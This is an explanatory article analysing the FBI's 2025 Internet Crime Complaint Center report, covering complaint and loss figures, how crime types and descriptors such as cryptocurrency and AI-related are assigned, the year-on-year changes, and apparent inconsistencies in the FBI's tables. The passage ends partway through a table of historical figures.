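# The FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Report: $20.9 Billion in Reported Losses, One Million Complaints and the Role of AI

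## What the FBI reported in April 2026

People and businesses filed 1,008,597 complaints with the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025 and reported $20.877 billion in losses from online crime, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. IC3 is the office of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that collects such complaints from the public. Losses were 26% higher than the $16.6 billion reported in 2024. Complaints rose by about 17% from 859,532 in 2024, a figure given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

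Reported losses passed $20 billion for the first time, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), and complaints reached one million for the first time, according to *AI and Cryptocurrency Scams Are Costing Americans Billions, FBI Reports* by the security company Fortra. The FBI released the report on Monday, April 6, 2026, according to Alston & Bird and Infosecurity Magazine. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* gives the release day as Tuesday, probably because the article ran a day later.

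### The complaint center

IC3 opened in May 2000 as the Internet Fraud Complaint Center. It took its present name in October 2003 because fraud complaints kept overlapping with other matters such as hacking and extortion, according to IC3's *About Us* page. The center received a few thousand complaints a month in its early days and now receives almost 3,000 a day. The FBI puts the total since 2000 at more than 10 million, so roughly one complaint in ten dates from 2025.

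Anyone who believes an online crime has affected them can file a complaint with IC3, and so can someone acting for them. Citizens of other countries can also file, according to IC3's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. Complaints came from more than 200 countries in 2025. The United States had the most, followed by Canada, India and Japan. Complaints from outside the United States accounted for almost $1.6 billion of the reported losses. People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints, more than any other age group in the FBI's tables, although complainants do not have to give their age.

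IC3 asks people on its home page to report even if they are unsure whether their complaint qualifies. On the form, complainants give their contact details, whatever they know about the offender, the accounts and dates of any payments, the total loss, and a description of what happened. They cannot attach files, so they keep their receipts and chat logs in case an investigator asks for them later. They must also accept a warning that false information can lead to a fine or prison.

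Analysts at IC3 then review the complaints and pass information to law enforcement agencies. IC3 itself does not investigate, and the agency that receives a complaint decides whether to pursue it. IC3 says in a brochure that its staff group related complaints into a single referral, which can make a case large enough to prosecute. One such case concerned a call center in Noida, India, whose operators posed as technical support staff and US officials. Victims' complaints to IC3 linked the network to more than $48.7 million in losses, and the FBI says this total helped encourage India's Central Bureau of Investigation to pursue it. Indian officers arrested six people in December 2025.

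Some complaints lead to action within days or hours. An IC3 team asks banks to freeze stolen money before the thieves can move it. The team tried this in 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take. In a separate effort, Operation Level Up, agents use complaint data to find and warn people who are sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments. They notified 3,780 people in 2025, 78% of whom did not yet know they were victims. The numbers of incidents and people are small compared with the million complaints, and most people who file are unlikely to get a personal reply.

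IC3 also uses the same data for its annual report, which the FBI describes as part of the center's prevention work. The center adds up the year's complaints and publishes the trends so that the public can recognize the schemes. As CyberScoop points out, the figures rest entirely on what people chose to submit. They don't come from a survey of a population sample. They also reflect the data at the time of the report, and analysts may later reclassify a complaint or revise its loss.

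### One complaint and its labels

The FBI's tables rely mainly on four terms, and a hypothetical case shows how they fit together. A 68-year-old retired teacher sees a video on social media in which a famous investor recommends a trading site. The video is a deepfake, in which someone used AI to fabricate the investor's face and voice. The teacher buys $40,000 of cryptocurrency and sends it to the site, where the account page soon shows a balance of $95,000. When the teacher tries to withdraw the money, the site's operators demand $6,000 in taxes. The teacher pays, and the site disappears. The FBI describes fake profits followed by invented fees as the usual course of a cryptocurrency investment scam.

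The teacher reports all this to IC3, which counts the report as one of the 1,008,597 complaints. A complaint is one person's account, not a finding that a crime took place. Some people file more than once, so each complaint does not always represent a separate victim.

An analyst then assigns the complaint a crime type, in this case investment. The 2025 tables list 26 crime types, from phishing to charity fraud, and each complaint gets only one. If the teacher had heard about the site from an online romantic partner, the theft would also fit the FBI's definition of confidence or romance fraud, but it could be counted under only one of the two types.

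A descriptor is an extra label for the tool or medium involved. The FBI uses three (cryptocurrency, AI related, and crimes against children), and a complaint of any crime type can have one or more. The teacher's complaint gets the cryptocurrency descriptor. It also gets the AI descriptor if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)", which is the FBI's only test for an AI-related complaint. The label therefore applies if the teacher writes that the video turned out to be an AI fake, but a teacher who still believes the investor made the video may not mention AI, and the same crime is then not counted as AI related.

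The adjusted loss is the dollar figure that IC3 records after its review. The teacher might well enter $95,000, the balance on the screen, but an analyst would presumably record the $46,000 that the teacher actually sent. This is a guess, because the FBI's report gives no formula for the adjustment.

Assuming that the teacher did mention AI, the complaint and its $46,000 would form part of all the following totals:

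| Where the complaint appears | Kind of label | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | None | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion |
| Cyber-enabled fraud | Group of crime types | 452,868 | $17.697 billion |
| Investment | Crime type | 72,984 | $8.649 billion |
| Cryptocurrency | Descriptor | 181,565 | $11.367 billion |
| AI related | Descriptor | 22,364 | $893 million |

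The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The headline total includes the $46,000 once, under its crime type, but adding the cryptocurrency losses to the investment losses would count it twice.

### Cyber-enabled fraud

Cyber-enabled fraud, in the second row of the table, is the FBI's name for deception that criminals carry out through the internet or other technology, as opposed to breaking into computers. It accounts for 45% of the complaints in 2025 and almost 85% of the losses. These figures imply an average loss of about $39,000 per cyber-enabled fraud complaint, compared with about $5,700 for all other complaints.

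The FBI does not list the crime types in the group, but they can be worked out from its tables. The combined figures for 16 of the 26 types exactly match the FBI's totals for the group, 452,868 complaints and $17,697,074,980 in losses. The 16 include investment fraud, business email compromise (in which criminals hijack or imitate business communications to redirect payments), fake technical support, romance scams and goods that never arrive.

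The FBI includes extortion (89,129 complaints) in the group, although an extortionist works by threats and need not deceive anyone. It leaves out phishing (191,561 complaints), although it defines phishing as messages that claim to be from a legitimate company. Adding phishing would raise the group's share of complaints from 45% to 64% and its share of losses from 85% to 86%. Removing extortion instead would lower the shares to 36% and 84%. These choices greatly affect the share of complaints but hardly change the share of losses, because neither crime accounts for much of the reported money.

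Intrusions make up a small part of the report. The FBI groups data breaches, ransomware, other malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and SIM swaps (the theft of a victim's phone number) as "cyber threats". Together these five types account for 10,153 complaints and $518 million, or about 1% of complaints and 2.5% of losses. The dollar figure is probably too low, since the FBI normally leaves lost business and repair costs out of ransomware losses and some victims report no amount. Even so, most of the reported losses are money that victims sent to criminals because they believed a false story.

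### The first count of AI

AI could plausibly help with that kind of crime, since current systems can write fluent messages, hold conversations and imitate faces and voices. The 2025 report is the first to count AI-related complaints. The FBI recorded 22,364 of them, with adjusted losses of $893 million. KTVU headlined its story *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*. In a table comparing three years of complaints from older people, the FBI marks the AI descriptor as "not captured" in 2023 and 2024.

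The new AI figure cannot by itself show that AI contributed to the 26% rise in losses, because there is no 2024 figure to compare it with. AI-related losses may have doubled in 2025, or they may have stayed level while IC3 began to label them. Fortra's blog post nevertheless singles out the role of AI and cryptocurrency "in increasing those losses".

AI-related complaints account for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Total losses grew by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Losses that complainants themselves connected with AI came to $893 million in 2025, so the increase in those losses accounts for at most about a fifth of the total growth. There were almost certainly some AI-related losses in 2024 too, since IC3 warned in December of that year that criminals were using generative AI for financial fraud. The share is therefore almost certainly smaller than a fifth, and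 it could be much smaller.

The true effect of AI could be larger or smaller than that figure. A complaint that mentions AI may describe a scam that would have worked without it. The retired teacher, for example, might have trusted an ordinary advertisement with the investor's photograph. Other victims may have chatted with a language model for weeks, or watched a convincing deepfake, without suspecting it. The FBI believes that many victims of investment scams do not realize how far AI may be involved. The count does not measure how often criminals used AI without the victim noticing, or how much more money they took because they used it, so it cannot show how much of the $4.3 billion increase AI explains.

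## How complaints are counted and what the one million contain

A complaint to IC3 starts on the FBI's online form, which has seven steps and many optional fields. According to *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026), a guide from the US Department of Justice's Office for Victims of Crime, complainants must give an address, phone number and email address. They must also say whether they sent or lost money and, if so, how much in total. They can leave the step about the offender blank. They have to finish the form in one sitting because they cannot save it.

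The form has no field for choosing a crime type. In June 2026, two months after the FBI published its first count of AI-related complaints, none of the form's questions or instructions mentioned AI, though people who filed in 2025 may have seen slightly different wording. Victims have to bring up AI themselves, most likely in the 3,500-character box for describing the incident. The Office for Victims of Crime advises them to concentrate on payments and the scammer's contact details, and discourages long accounts of how the scam unfolded. This advice is sensible for tracing money, but victims who follow it may leave out the cloned voice or the fake video.

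The form lists cryptocurrency among eight types of payment and has separate fields for wallet addresses and transaction codes. The retired teacher in the earlier example would probably select it, giving IC3 the reference to virtual currency it needs to apply the cryptocurrency descriptor. The form has nothing similar for AI, so the AI count probably misses a larger share of the relevant cases than the cryptocurrency count does.

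### From the form to the published tables

People cannot cancel a complaint once they have filed it. IC3 says on its website that it will review what they sent, but the FBI says only that analysts review complaints "as appropriate" in its 2025 report. According to the FBI's *2018 Internet Crime Report*, an analyst reviewed each complaint. IC3 was then receiving an average of more than 900 complaints a day, about a third of the present number. The FBI does not say how many complaints, if any, now go without a review, or how it assigns a crime type to them.

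In 2018 an analyst could also assign several crime types to one complaint, so the same complaint could appear in two or three rows of the table. Each complaint now gets only one type, so readers can add up the rows without counting any complaint twice.

Analysts may reclassify a complaint later, but the FBI does not appear to revise its published counts. For every crime type, the 2025 report gives the same 2024 figure as the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*, published a year earlier. The comparison between the two years therefore does not reflect any reclassification of 2024 complaints since then.

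### The largest crime types

The table lists the 12 largest crime types of 2025 with their 2024 counts. The last column and the row for complaints with no listed type are calculations from the FBI's figures.

| Crime type | 2025 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing/spoofing | 191,561 | 193,407 | −1,846 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 86,415 | +2,714 |
| Investment | 72,984 | 47,919 | +25,065 |
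| Personal data breach | 67,456 | 64,882 | +2,574 |
| Non-payment/non-delivery | 56,478 | 49,572 | +6,906 |
| Tech/customer support | 47,794 | 36,002 | +11,792 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 17,367 | +15,057 |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | 21,403 | +10,272 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 21,442 | +3,326 |
| Employment | 24,688 | 20,044 | +4,644 |
| Confidence/romance | 23,159 | 17,910 | +5,249 |
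| Harassment/stalking | 21,557 | 11,672 | +9,885 |
| The 14 smaller types | 84,779 | 63,830 | +20,949 |
| No listed type | 240,145 | 207,667 | +32,478 |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 859,532 | +149,065 |

Phishing and spoofing account for 19% of all complaints. A person can report a phishing message without having believed it. One example is the toll scam, typically a text message demanding payment of an invented road toll, although the FBI does not say which crime type it assigns these scams to. The FBI counted 59,271 complaints about them in 2024, with total losses of $129,624, or about $2 per complaint, so nearly everyone who reported one had presumably paid nothing.

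Most extortion complaints seem to involve sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images unless the victim sends money or more images. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, which make up at least 84% of extortion complaints if analysts classed them all as extortion. People under 30 filed slightly more than half of the sextortion submissions that included an age, and extortion accounts for 42% of all complaints from people under 20. IC3 passed more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Reported losses average only about $700 per submission, so sextortion is easy to miss in a ranking by money lost.

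Investment fraud is the reverse, with 7% of complaints but 41% of losses. The fourth-largest type, personal data breach, covers the exposure or theft of an individual's private information. Intrusions into the systems of companies and other organizations are a separate type, data breach, which had only 3,963 complaints.

### Complaints under no listed type

The 26 crime types in the FBI's table add up to 768,452 complaints. The remaining 240,145, or 24% of the total, are not listed under any type, and they outnumber even the phishing complaints. They are separate from the category "Other", which has its own row in the table with 20,031 complaints. The unlisted share was also 24% in 2024.

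The FBI does not explain the gap in either report. It says in both that each complaint has one crime type, which makes the missing quarter harder to understand. A likely explanation comes from the 2018 report, in which the FBI used the type "No Lead Value" for complaints too incomplete to determine a crime type. There were 36,936 of them that year, the fourth-highest count in the table, and they had no recorded losses.

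The "No Lead Value" label no longer appears in the annual reports, but IC3 still uses it. In a 2024 table for a single state that the FBI published online, 1,554 complaints have the label. The state's name is not in the table, but the totals match Alabama's in the annual report to within one complaint and one dollar. The crime types account for all of Alabama's complaints only if the "No Lead Value" row, about a fifth of the total, is included. The label also applies to 86 of the 1,686 complaints in a state table of cryptocurrency complaints that the FBI published for 2025.

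Incomplete complaints therefore probably make up most of the gap, but they can't account for all of it. "No Lead Value" complaints have losses of zero in all three tables, yet national losses for the 26 listed types add up to about $20.3 billion in 2025, some $580 million less than the headline total, so some complaints with losses must also lack a listed type. Perhaps analysts had not classified them when the FBI compiled the report, or perhaps IC3 has other, unpublished labels.

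The gap is wider among complaints that mention AI. The listed crime types account for 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, which leaves 8,868, or 40%, with no listed type. The FBI's tables do not show what kind of crime these complaints reported, or whether they had enough information to identify one.

### What grew between 2024 and 2025

IC3 received 149,065 more complaints in 2025 than in 2024, a rise of 17%. Investment fraud added the most of any listed type, with 25,065 more complaints (up 52%). Government impersonation added 15,057 (up 87%) and tech support fraud added 11,792 (up 33%). These three types account for 35% of the increase. Complaints with no crime type listed in the tables account for another 22%.

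Complaints about the two largest crime types barely changed, with phishing down about 1% and extortion up 3%. Among the larger types, the fastest growth was mainly in frauds where a criminal spends a long time deceiving one victim. For example, complaints about tech support fraud and government impersonation, which the FBI treats as the two kinds of call center fraud, together rose by half, from 53,369 to 80,218. Harassment and stalking complaints grew by 85%, although these rarely involve much money.

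Complaints rose by 17% overall, but those that give a US state or territory rose by 32%, from 695,516 to 920,323. Complaints from the United Kingdom fell from 102,692 to 4,106, close to the 3,970 that IC3 received from there in 2018. Excluding the United Kingdom, total complaints rose by 33%. The FBI does not explain the high British figure for 2024 or the drop that followed. A drop of 96% in one year looks more like a change in how complaints reached IC3 than a change in crime, but that is a guess. The FBI does not break down the British complaints by crime type, so we cannot tell which rows of the table would have grown faster without them, or whether phishing would still have fallen.

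Recorded complaints from every age group rose by at least 36%, about twice the overall rate, partly because far more people gave their age. The share of complaints without an age fell from 37% in 2024 to 22% in 2025.

The FBI also changed its broader groupings between the two reports, so the totals for "cyber threats" are not directly comparable. It counted 263,455 of these complaints in 2024 and 10,153 in 2025, but the 2024 figure matches a group that includes phishing and personal data breaches, which the 2025 group excludes. Complaints for the five crime types in the 2025 group rose by 21%, from 8,370 to 10,153.

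A smaller change affects the published total for cyber-enabled fraud, which rose 36%, from 333,981 complaints in 2024 to 452,868 in 2025. The 2024 total matches the sum of the same crime types without identity theft, and adding identity theft to that year lowers the rise to 27%. In 2025 IC3 also changed crimes against children, which had 4,472 complaints in 2024, from a crime type to a descriptor, so it now counts those complaints under other types such as extortion.

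### Why a million complaints is not a million victims

News outlets often report the number of complaints as a number of people. According to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025), nearly 860,000 people filed complaints in 2024. The FBI's figure for that year counts forms, and one crime can produce more than one form. IC3 tells people who learn something new about their case to file another complaint, since they cannot change the first. The form has room for ten payments, and the Office for Victims of Crime says that victims with more can submit a second form or describe the rest in the text. A victim and a relative may also report the same theft separately.

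IC3 could catch some of these cases, because the form includes a question about whether the complaint updates an earlier one. The FBI says it removes duplicate losses as far as possible, but it does not say this about duplicate complaints or estimate their number. The count can also understate the number of victims, because a company that reports the theft of its customer records files one complaint even if the criminals took the details of thousands of people.

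Most complaints do not involve a reported loss. According to the FBI, people reported an actual loss in only 256,256 of the 859,532 complaints in 2024, or 30%. The other 603,276 could include phishing messages that the recipient recognized, extortion demands that the victim refused to pay, and stolen data that nobody had yet used.

The FBI gives no equivalent figure in its 2025 report. If the share stayed at 30%, about 300,000 of the million complaints involved a loss. The actual number may well be higher, since the growth in complaints came largely from investment fraud and other crimes in which victims usually pay, while phishing stayed level.

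The missing figure is also needed to calculate the average loss. The FBI's average for 2025, $20,699, is the total losses divided by all complaints, including those with no loss. The average for 2024, $19,372, was calculated the same way. Insurance Journal (2025) nevertheless called it the average cost of a loss, and Axios gave it as the amount the average victim lost. Dividing the 2024 losses by the 256,256 complaints that reported a loss gives about $65,000, more than three times as much.

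## How losses are calculated and where the $20.9 billion came from

The FBI's loss total is the sum of the adjusted losses for all complaints IC3 received in 2025. Each complaint has a single adjusted loss, which starts as the total the complainant enters on the form. An analyst can then change it. If no analyst reviews the complaint, the complainant's figure presumably stands. Notes and tables in the FBI's annual reports show some of the adjustment rules.

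IC3 removes duplicate losses "as much as possible". Suppose the retired teacher in the earlier example, who lost $46,000, pays another $5,000 to a fake firm that promises to recover the money. The teacher files a second complaint and enters the full $51,000 lost so far. Adding the two complaints would give $97,000, so an analyst who notices the link should count only $5,000 from the second.

The note about duplicate losses is new, as the FBI mentioned only duplicate complaints in its report for 2024. If IC3 began removing duplicate losses in 2025, losses grew by more than the published figures indicate. But the FBI may have described an old practice for the first time.

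IC3 also converts losses in foreign currencies to US dollars "when possible". The FBI does not say which day's exchange rate it uses, or what it records when it cannot convert a loss. It also does not say how it converts losses in cryptocurrency, whose price can change a lot between the theft and the complaint.

An adjusted loss covers everything lost in a complaint, even if the victim paid in several ways. In a May 2026 supplement, the FBI (2026) counted 13,460 complaints involving cryptocurrency kiosks, which are machines that exchange cash for cryptocurrency, with losses of $389 million. It warned that these victims may also have paid in other ways, so some of the money may not have gone through a kiosk. Similarly, the $1.4 billion in losses from recovery scams may include what victims lost in the original scam.

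### Frozen and recovered money

Some victims get money back, but the FBI does not say whether it subtracts that money from the adjusted loss. In 2025, IC3's Recovery Asset Team got banks to freeze $679 million, or 58% of what thieves had tried to take in the team's cases.

For example, in March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri reported an email that appeared to come from a title company and gave instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The team had the receiving account frozen. In April, a city government office in Oregon fell for a similar fraud and wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank checked with the city's bank, which recalled the transfer.

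The FBI still calls the $6 million the city's "reported loss". It also says that people over 60 had $65.4 million in reported losses in the team's cases, of which the team froze $32.9 million. This wording suggests that the published losses include frozen money, although a reported loss may not be the same as an adjusted loss.

Whether the $20.9 billion total includes frozen money makes little difference to its size. If it includes all of it, and victims eventually got all of it back, their net loss was about $20.2 billion. The growth rate would hardly change, because the team also froze $562 million in 2024.

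The 58% success rate applies only to the cases the team took on. The money it froze equaled about 3% of all reported losses. The success rate was 66% in 2024. It fell in 2025 because the amount thieves tried to take in the team's cases grew by 37%, while the amount frozen grew by only 21%.

The team seems to help older people least with investment fraud, which accounts for 45% of losses among people over 60. Only 64 of the team's 642 incidents involving that age group were investment frauds, probably because most of these victims pay in cryptocurrency, which banks can't freeze once it has been sent.

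The authorities can still seize cryptocurrency, but it takes longer. A man in Trumbull County, Ohio, and his sister lost more than $1 million in a scam that began with a wrong-number text message, according to the US Justice Department. He filed a complaint with IC3 in November 2024, and nine months later the government asked a court for the forfeiture of about $325,000 in Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. A federal task force has restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*.

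The published totals for the year of the complaint probably never reflect such recoveries. For every crime type, the FBI's 2025 report lists the same 2024 loss, to the dollar, as the 2024 report did, so the FBI does not seem to have updated those figures for money recovered since then. The totals also exclude money that victims never sent. The FBI estimates that warnings from Operation Level Up saved people $226 million in 2025.

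### Whose losses they were

Complaints that give a US state or territory account for $18.9 billion, or 91%, of the $20.9 billion total, and almost $1.6 billion came from complaints outside the United States. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* is therefore a little loose in saying that cybercrime "defrauded Americans of nearly $21 billion". Some of the $18.9 billion was lost by companies and public bodies, and the FBI sorts complaints by location, not by citizenship.

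### Losses by crime type

The table lists the ten crime types with the largest losses in 2025, in millions of dollars. The changes, averages and last three rows are calculations from the FBI's figures. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Crime type | 2025 losses | 2024 losses | Change | Average per complaint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 8,649 | 6,571 | +2,078 | $118,500 |
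| Business email compromise | 3,047 | 2,770 | +276 | $123,000 |
| Tech/customer support | 2,135 | 1,465 | +670 | $44,700 |
| Personal data breach | 1,315 | 1,453 | −138 | $19,500 |
| Confidence/romance | 929 | 672 | +257 | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 798 | 406 | +392 | $24,600 |
| Other | 512 | 280 | +232 | $25,600 |
| Non-payment/non-delivery | 503 | 785 | −282 | $8,900 |
| Data breach | 435 | 365 | +70 | $109,800 |
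| Employment | 363 | 264 | +99 | $14,700 |
| The 16 smaller types | 1,610 | 1,057 | +552 | $4,100 |
| No listed type | 582 | 562 | +19 | $2,400 |
| All complaints | 20,877 | 16,651 | +4,226 | $20,700 |

Investment fraud, business email compromise and tech support fraud account for two-thirds of the losses but 14% of the complaints. Phishing, the most common crime type, accounts for 1% of the losses.

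The 2024 total in the last row is slightly higher than the $16.6 billion the FBI published. Multiplying the FBI's average loss for that year by the number of complaints gives $16.65 billion. On that basis, losses rose by $4.23 billion, or 25%. The FBI's 26% seems to come from the rounded $16.6 billion.

### What the average hides

The published average of $20,699 includes complaints with no loss. Among the 2024 complaints that reported a loss, the average was about $65,000.

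Even the higher figure is a poor guide to a typical loss, because a few complaints involve very large losses. People over 60 in the District of Columbia reported losses of $251 million in 267 complaints in 2024, but only $10 million in 382 complaints in 2025. One or two victims probably account for most of the 2024 figure, which was 5% of the national losses for that age group. The FBI does not publish the median loss, which would be a better guide.

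The FBI also changed how it calculates the average loss for people over 60. The 2025 average of $38,500 divides losses by all 201,266 complaints from this age group. The same calculation for 2024 gives about $33,200, so the average rose by 16%. The FBI's published average for 2024 was $83,000, which makes the loss appear to have halved. That figure would fit a count of roughly 59,000 complaints, perhaps those that reported a loss.

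### Where the growth came from

Investment fraud accounts for about half of the rise in losses between 2024 and 2025. Tech support fraud accounts for another 16%, government impersonation for 9% and business email compromise for 7%.

Losses from investment fraud grew because more people reported it. Complaints rose by 52%, while the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. Business email compromise followed the same pattern, with 16% more complaints and a 5% lower average loss. The average loss rose in tech support fraud (10%) and government impersonation (5%), but complaints grew much faster in both. Any explanation of the growth, whether AI or something else, therefore has to account mainly for more reported frauds and only to a small extent for larger average losses.

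Gold courier scams are a small group of call center scams that involve especially large sums. Criminals posing as support staff or officials persuade victims to hand over cash or precious metals to a courier. The FBI counted about 725 complaints in 2025, with losses of $312 million, up from $219 million in 2024. The average loss in 2025 was about $430,000 per complaint.

Losses from non-payment and non-delivery fell by 36% in 2025, even though complaints rose by 14%. Losses had been unusually high in 2024, when they jumped from $310 million to $785 million. About $540 million of the 2024 total came from complaints that did not give an age, compared with about $100 million in 2025. Among people who gave their age, losses rose from $243 million in 2024 to $407 million in 2025. A few very large complaints, perhaps from companies, may therefore have inflated the 2024 total, but the FBI does not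 give enough detail to check.

Personal data breach losses also fell, by 10%, after nearly doubling the year before. In 2025, 71% of these losses were in complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency. Many of these were probably thefts by criminals who got into a victim's accounts or digital wallet, though the category's name suggests leaked records.

### A cryptocurrency investment fraud, step by step

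The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of the 2025 losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, more than to any other scheme. Criminal organizations based in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, and many of the people who message the targets are human trafficking victims doing forced labor.

A scammer usually makes contact by text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app. In one case described by the Justice Department, a woman in Lake County, Ohio, answered a text from an unknown number in November 2023. The sender chatted with her about hobbies and religion until she thought of the person as a friend. In other cases the scammer moves the victim to a messaging app and into a group of supposed investment experts. The FBI says scammers often use AI to help with these conversations.

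The victim then buys cryptocurrency, often through a genuine exchange. The Ohio woman opened an account at Crypto.com and followed her new friend's instructions. Next, the victim sends the coins to a fake investment platform, whose operators display invented profits. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024), they may let the victim withdraw a small amount early on to make the platform seem real. They also encourage larger deposits and may offer the victim a loan.

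When the victim tries to withdraw the rest, the operators demand taxes or fees, and each payment adds to the loss. The Ohio woman made several extra payments until she had no money left. Her "friend" then threatened to send people after her friends and family. She had lost her life savings, about $663,000 including money from a retirement account, and reported the loss to IC3.

Some victims lose money again to fake recovery firms. IC3 received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency in 2025, and some of the scammers pretended to work for IC3.

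An accurate adjusted loss for such a case would be the deposits plus the fees, minus any early withdrawal, and would exclude the invented profits. The FBI does not say whether its analysts calculate it this way. It also gives two totals for the same 61,559 complaints, $7.228 billion and $7.278 billion, without explaining the difference.

### Why cryptocurrency losses can't be added to the others

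Cryptocurrency scams were linked to $11.37 billion of the losses in 2025, or 54%, which the title of ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* rounds to half. Cryptocurrency is a descriptor rather than a crime type, so these losses overlap with those listed by crime type.

Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for 84% of losses from investment fraud, 57% from tech support scams and 42% from romance fraud, but only 3% from business email compromise, in which criminals usually redirect a bank transfer.

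AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026) lists investment scams ($8.6 billion), cryptocurrency fraud ($11.3 billion), tech support scams ($2.1 billion) and romance scams ($929 million) as four separate crimes. These figures add up to about $23 billion, more than the FBI's total for all crimes. Investment and cryptocurrency fraud alone add up to about $20 billion, but $7.28 billion of that is counted in both categories, so their combined losses are $12.7 billion.

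Cryptocurrency losses rose by 22% in 2025 while other losses rose by 30%, so the share of losses involving cryptocurrency fell from 56% to 54%. Even within investment fraud, losses that did not involve cryptocurrency grew faster, from about $750 million to $1.37 billion. One such fraud is the fake investment club, in which people on social media or messaging apps persuade victims to buy stocks. The FBI counted about 1,600 complaints about these clubs, with losses of $160 million.

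### Losses by age

Reported losses increase with age. The figures for complaints without an age, and all the averages and changes, are calculated. Several of the changes are approximate because the FBI rounds its totals.

| Age | 2025 complaints | 2024 losses | 2025 losses | Change in losses | Average per complaint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $22.5 million | $67.1 million | +198% | $2,100 |
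| 20–29 | 112,069 | $540 million | $563 million | +4% | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.4 billion | $1.7 billion | about +20% | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.2 billion | $3.0 billion | about +35% | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $2.5 billion | $3.7 billion | about +50% | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $4.9 billion | $7.7 billion | +59% | $38,500 |
| No age given | 218,829 | about $5.1 billion | about $4.1 billion | about −20% | $19,000 |

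For people aged 60 and over, complaints rose by 37% and losses by 59%. Some coverage, including HSToday's story and Click2Houston's *Texas among top US states in victims of cyber scams* (2026), wrongly gives 37% as the increase in losses. The two stories share enough wording to suggest a common source, possibly an FBI announcement. AARP correctly gives the increase in losses as about 60%.

Even so, 59% probably overstates the real change. Far more complainants gave their age in 2025, so the FBI could assign an age group to losses that it would have left out of the age breakdown the year before. Among losses with a known age, the share belonging to people over 60 rose from about 42% to 46%. If they had the same share of the losses without a known age in each year, their total losses grew by roughly 37%, which happens to match the mistaken figure. This correction is rough because many of the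 complaints without an age may have come from businesses.

Investment fraud accounts for most of the recorded increase in losses among older people. Their investment fraud losses nearly doubled, from $1.83 billion to $3.52 billion. They also account for 63% of all reported losses from romance fraud and 70% of those from fake lotteries and inheritances.

The growth in tech support fraud losses in 2025 came mainly from victims under 60, although the crime is usually associated with the elderly. Losses among people known to be under 60 rose from $137 million to $712 million, while losses among people over 60 rose by only 6%, to $1.04 billion. Losses from victims of unknown age changed little, so better recording of ages can't explain much of the increase. One possible cause is account takeover, in which criminals often pose as a bank's support staff to get into a customer's account. The FBI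 counted about 4,700 account takeover complaints, with losses of $360 million, but it does not say how many of them it classed as tech support fraud.

### The Oregon figures

At least one of the FBI's state figures must be wrong. According to the 2025 report, people in Oregon lost $546 million in complaints involving cryptocurrency but only $193 million in all complaints, even though the second figure should include the first. In every other state, complaints involving cryptocurrency account for between about 20% and 75% of losses. The share in Alaska is 46%, according to HSToday's *Alaskans Report Record-Breaking Financial Losses From Cyber-Enabled Crimes*.

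The cryptocurrency figure is more likely to be wrong. It implies an average loss of $251,000 across Oregon's 2,175 cryptocurrency complaints, four times the national average. South Carolina had losses of $119 million from almost the same number of complaints. In 2024, cryptocurrency accounted for $68 million of Oregon's $144 million in losses.

The higher figure is also hard to reconcile with the national total. About $350 million of that total remains after subtracting the losses from all states and territories and the almost $1.6 billion from abroad. If the cryptocurrency figure were right, Oregon's total would have to be at least $353 million higher, even if no Oregonians lost money in other ways. A typing error could explain the discrepancy, or an analyst may have corrected a huge loss after the FBI made one table but before it made the other.

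The FBI's 2024 table of cryptocurrency losses by crime type also shows signs of careless editing. Twelve amounts in a row are identical to amounts in the FBI's table of losses among people over 60, and in the same order, but 11 of the 12 are next to a different crime. As a result, cryptocurrency losses from SIM swaps appear as $28.5 million, more than the $26.0 million for all SIM swaps that year. The affected rows are small, and neither this error nor the Oregon one changes the national totals much, if at all. But it is worth checking a figure for a single state or a minor crime type against the other tables before quoting it.

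## How 2025 compares with earlier years

People reported losing $20.9 billion to online crime in 2025, more than the $13.3 billion total that the FBI's *2020 Internet Crime Report* gives for the five years from 2016 to 2020. Losses and complaints were both the highest on record in 2025, but both had grown faster in some earlier years. Losses grew about twice as fast in 2022 as in 2025, and faster still in 2021.

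The table covers selected years from 2001 and every year from 2017. The FBI published the figures for 2001 to 2015 in charts marking IC3's 25th anniversary. Those for 2017 and 2018 come from an FBI chart that the Bank of Israel reproduced. The changes, the amounts in 2025 dollars and the averages are calculations, mostly from rounded losses, so a growth rate may be off by a percentage point or so (the FBI, for example, gives 22% for 2023).

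| Year | Complaints | Change | Reported losses | Change | Losses in 2025 dollars | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 49,711 | | $17.8 million | | $32 million | $360 |
| 2005 | 231,493 | | $183 million | | $300 million | $790 |
| 2010 | 303,809 | | about $1 billion | | about $1.5 billion | about $3,500 |
| 2015 | 288,012 | | about $1 billion | | about $1.4 billion | about $3,600 |
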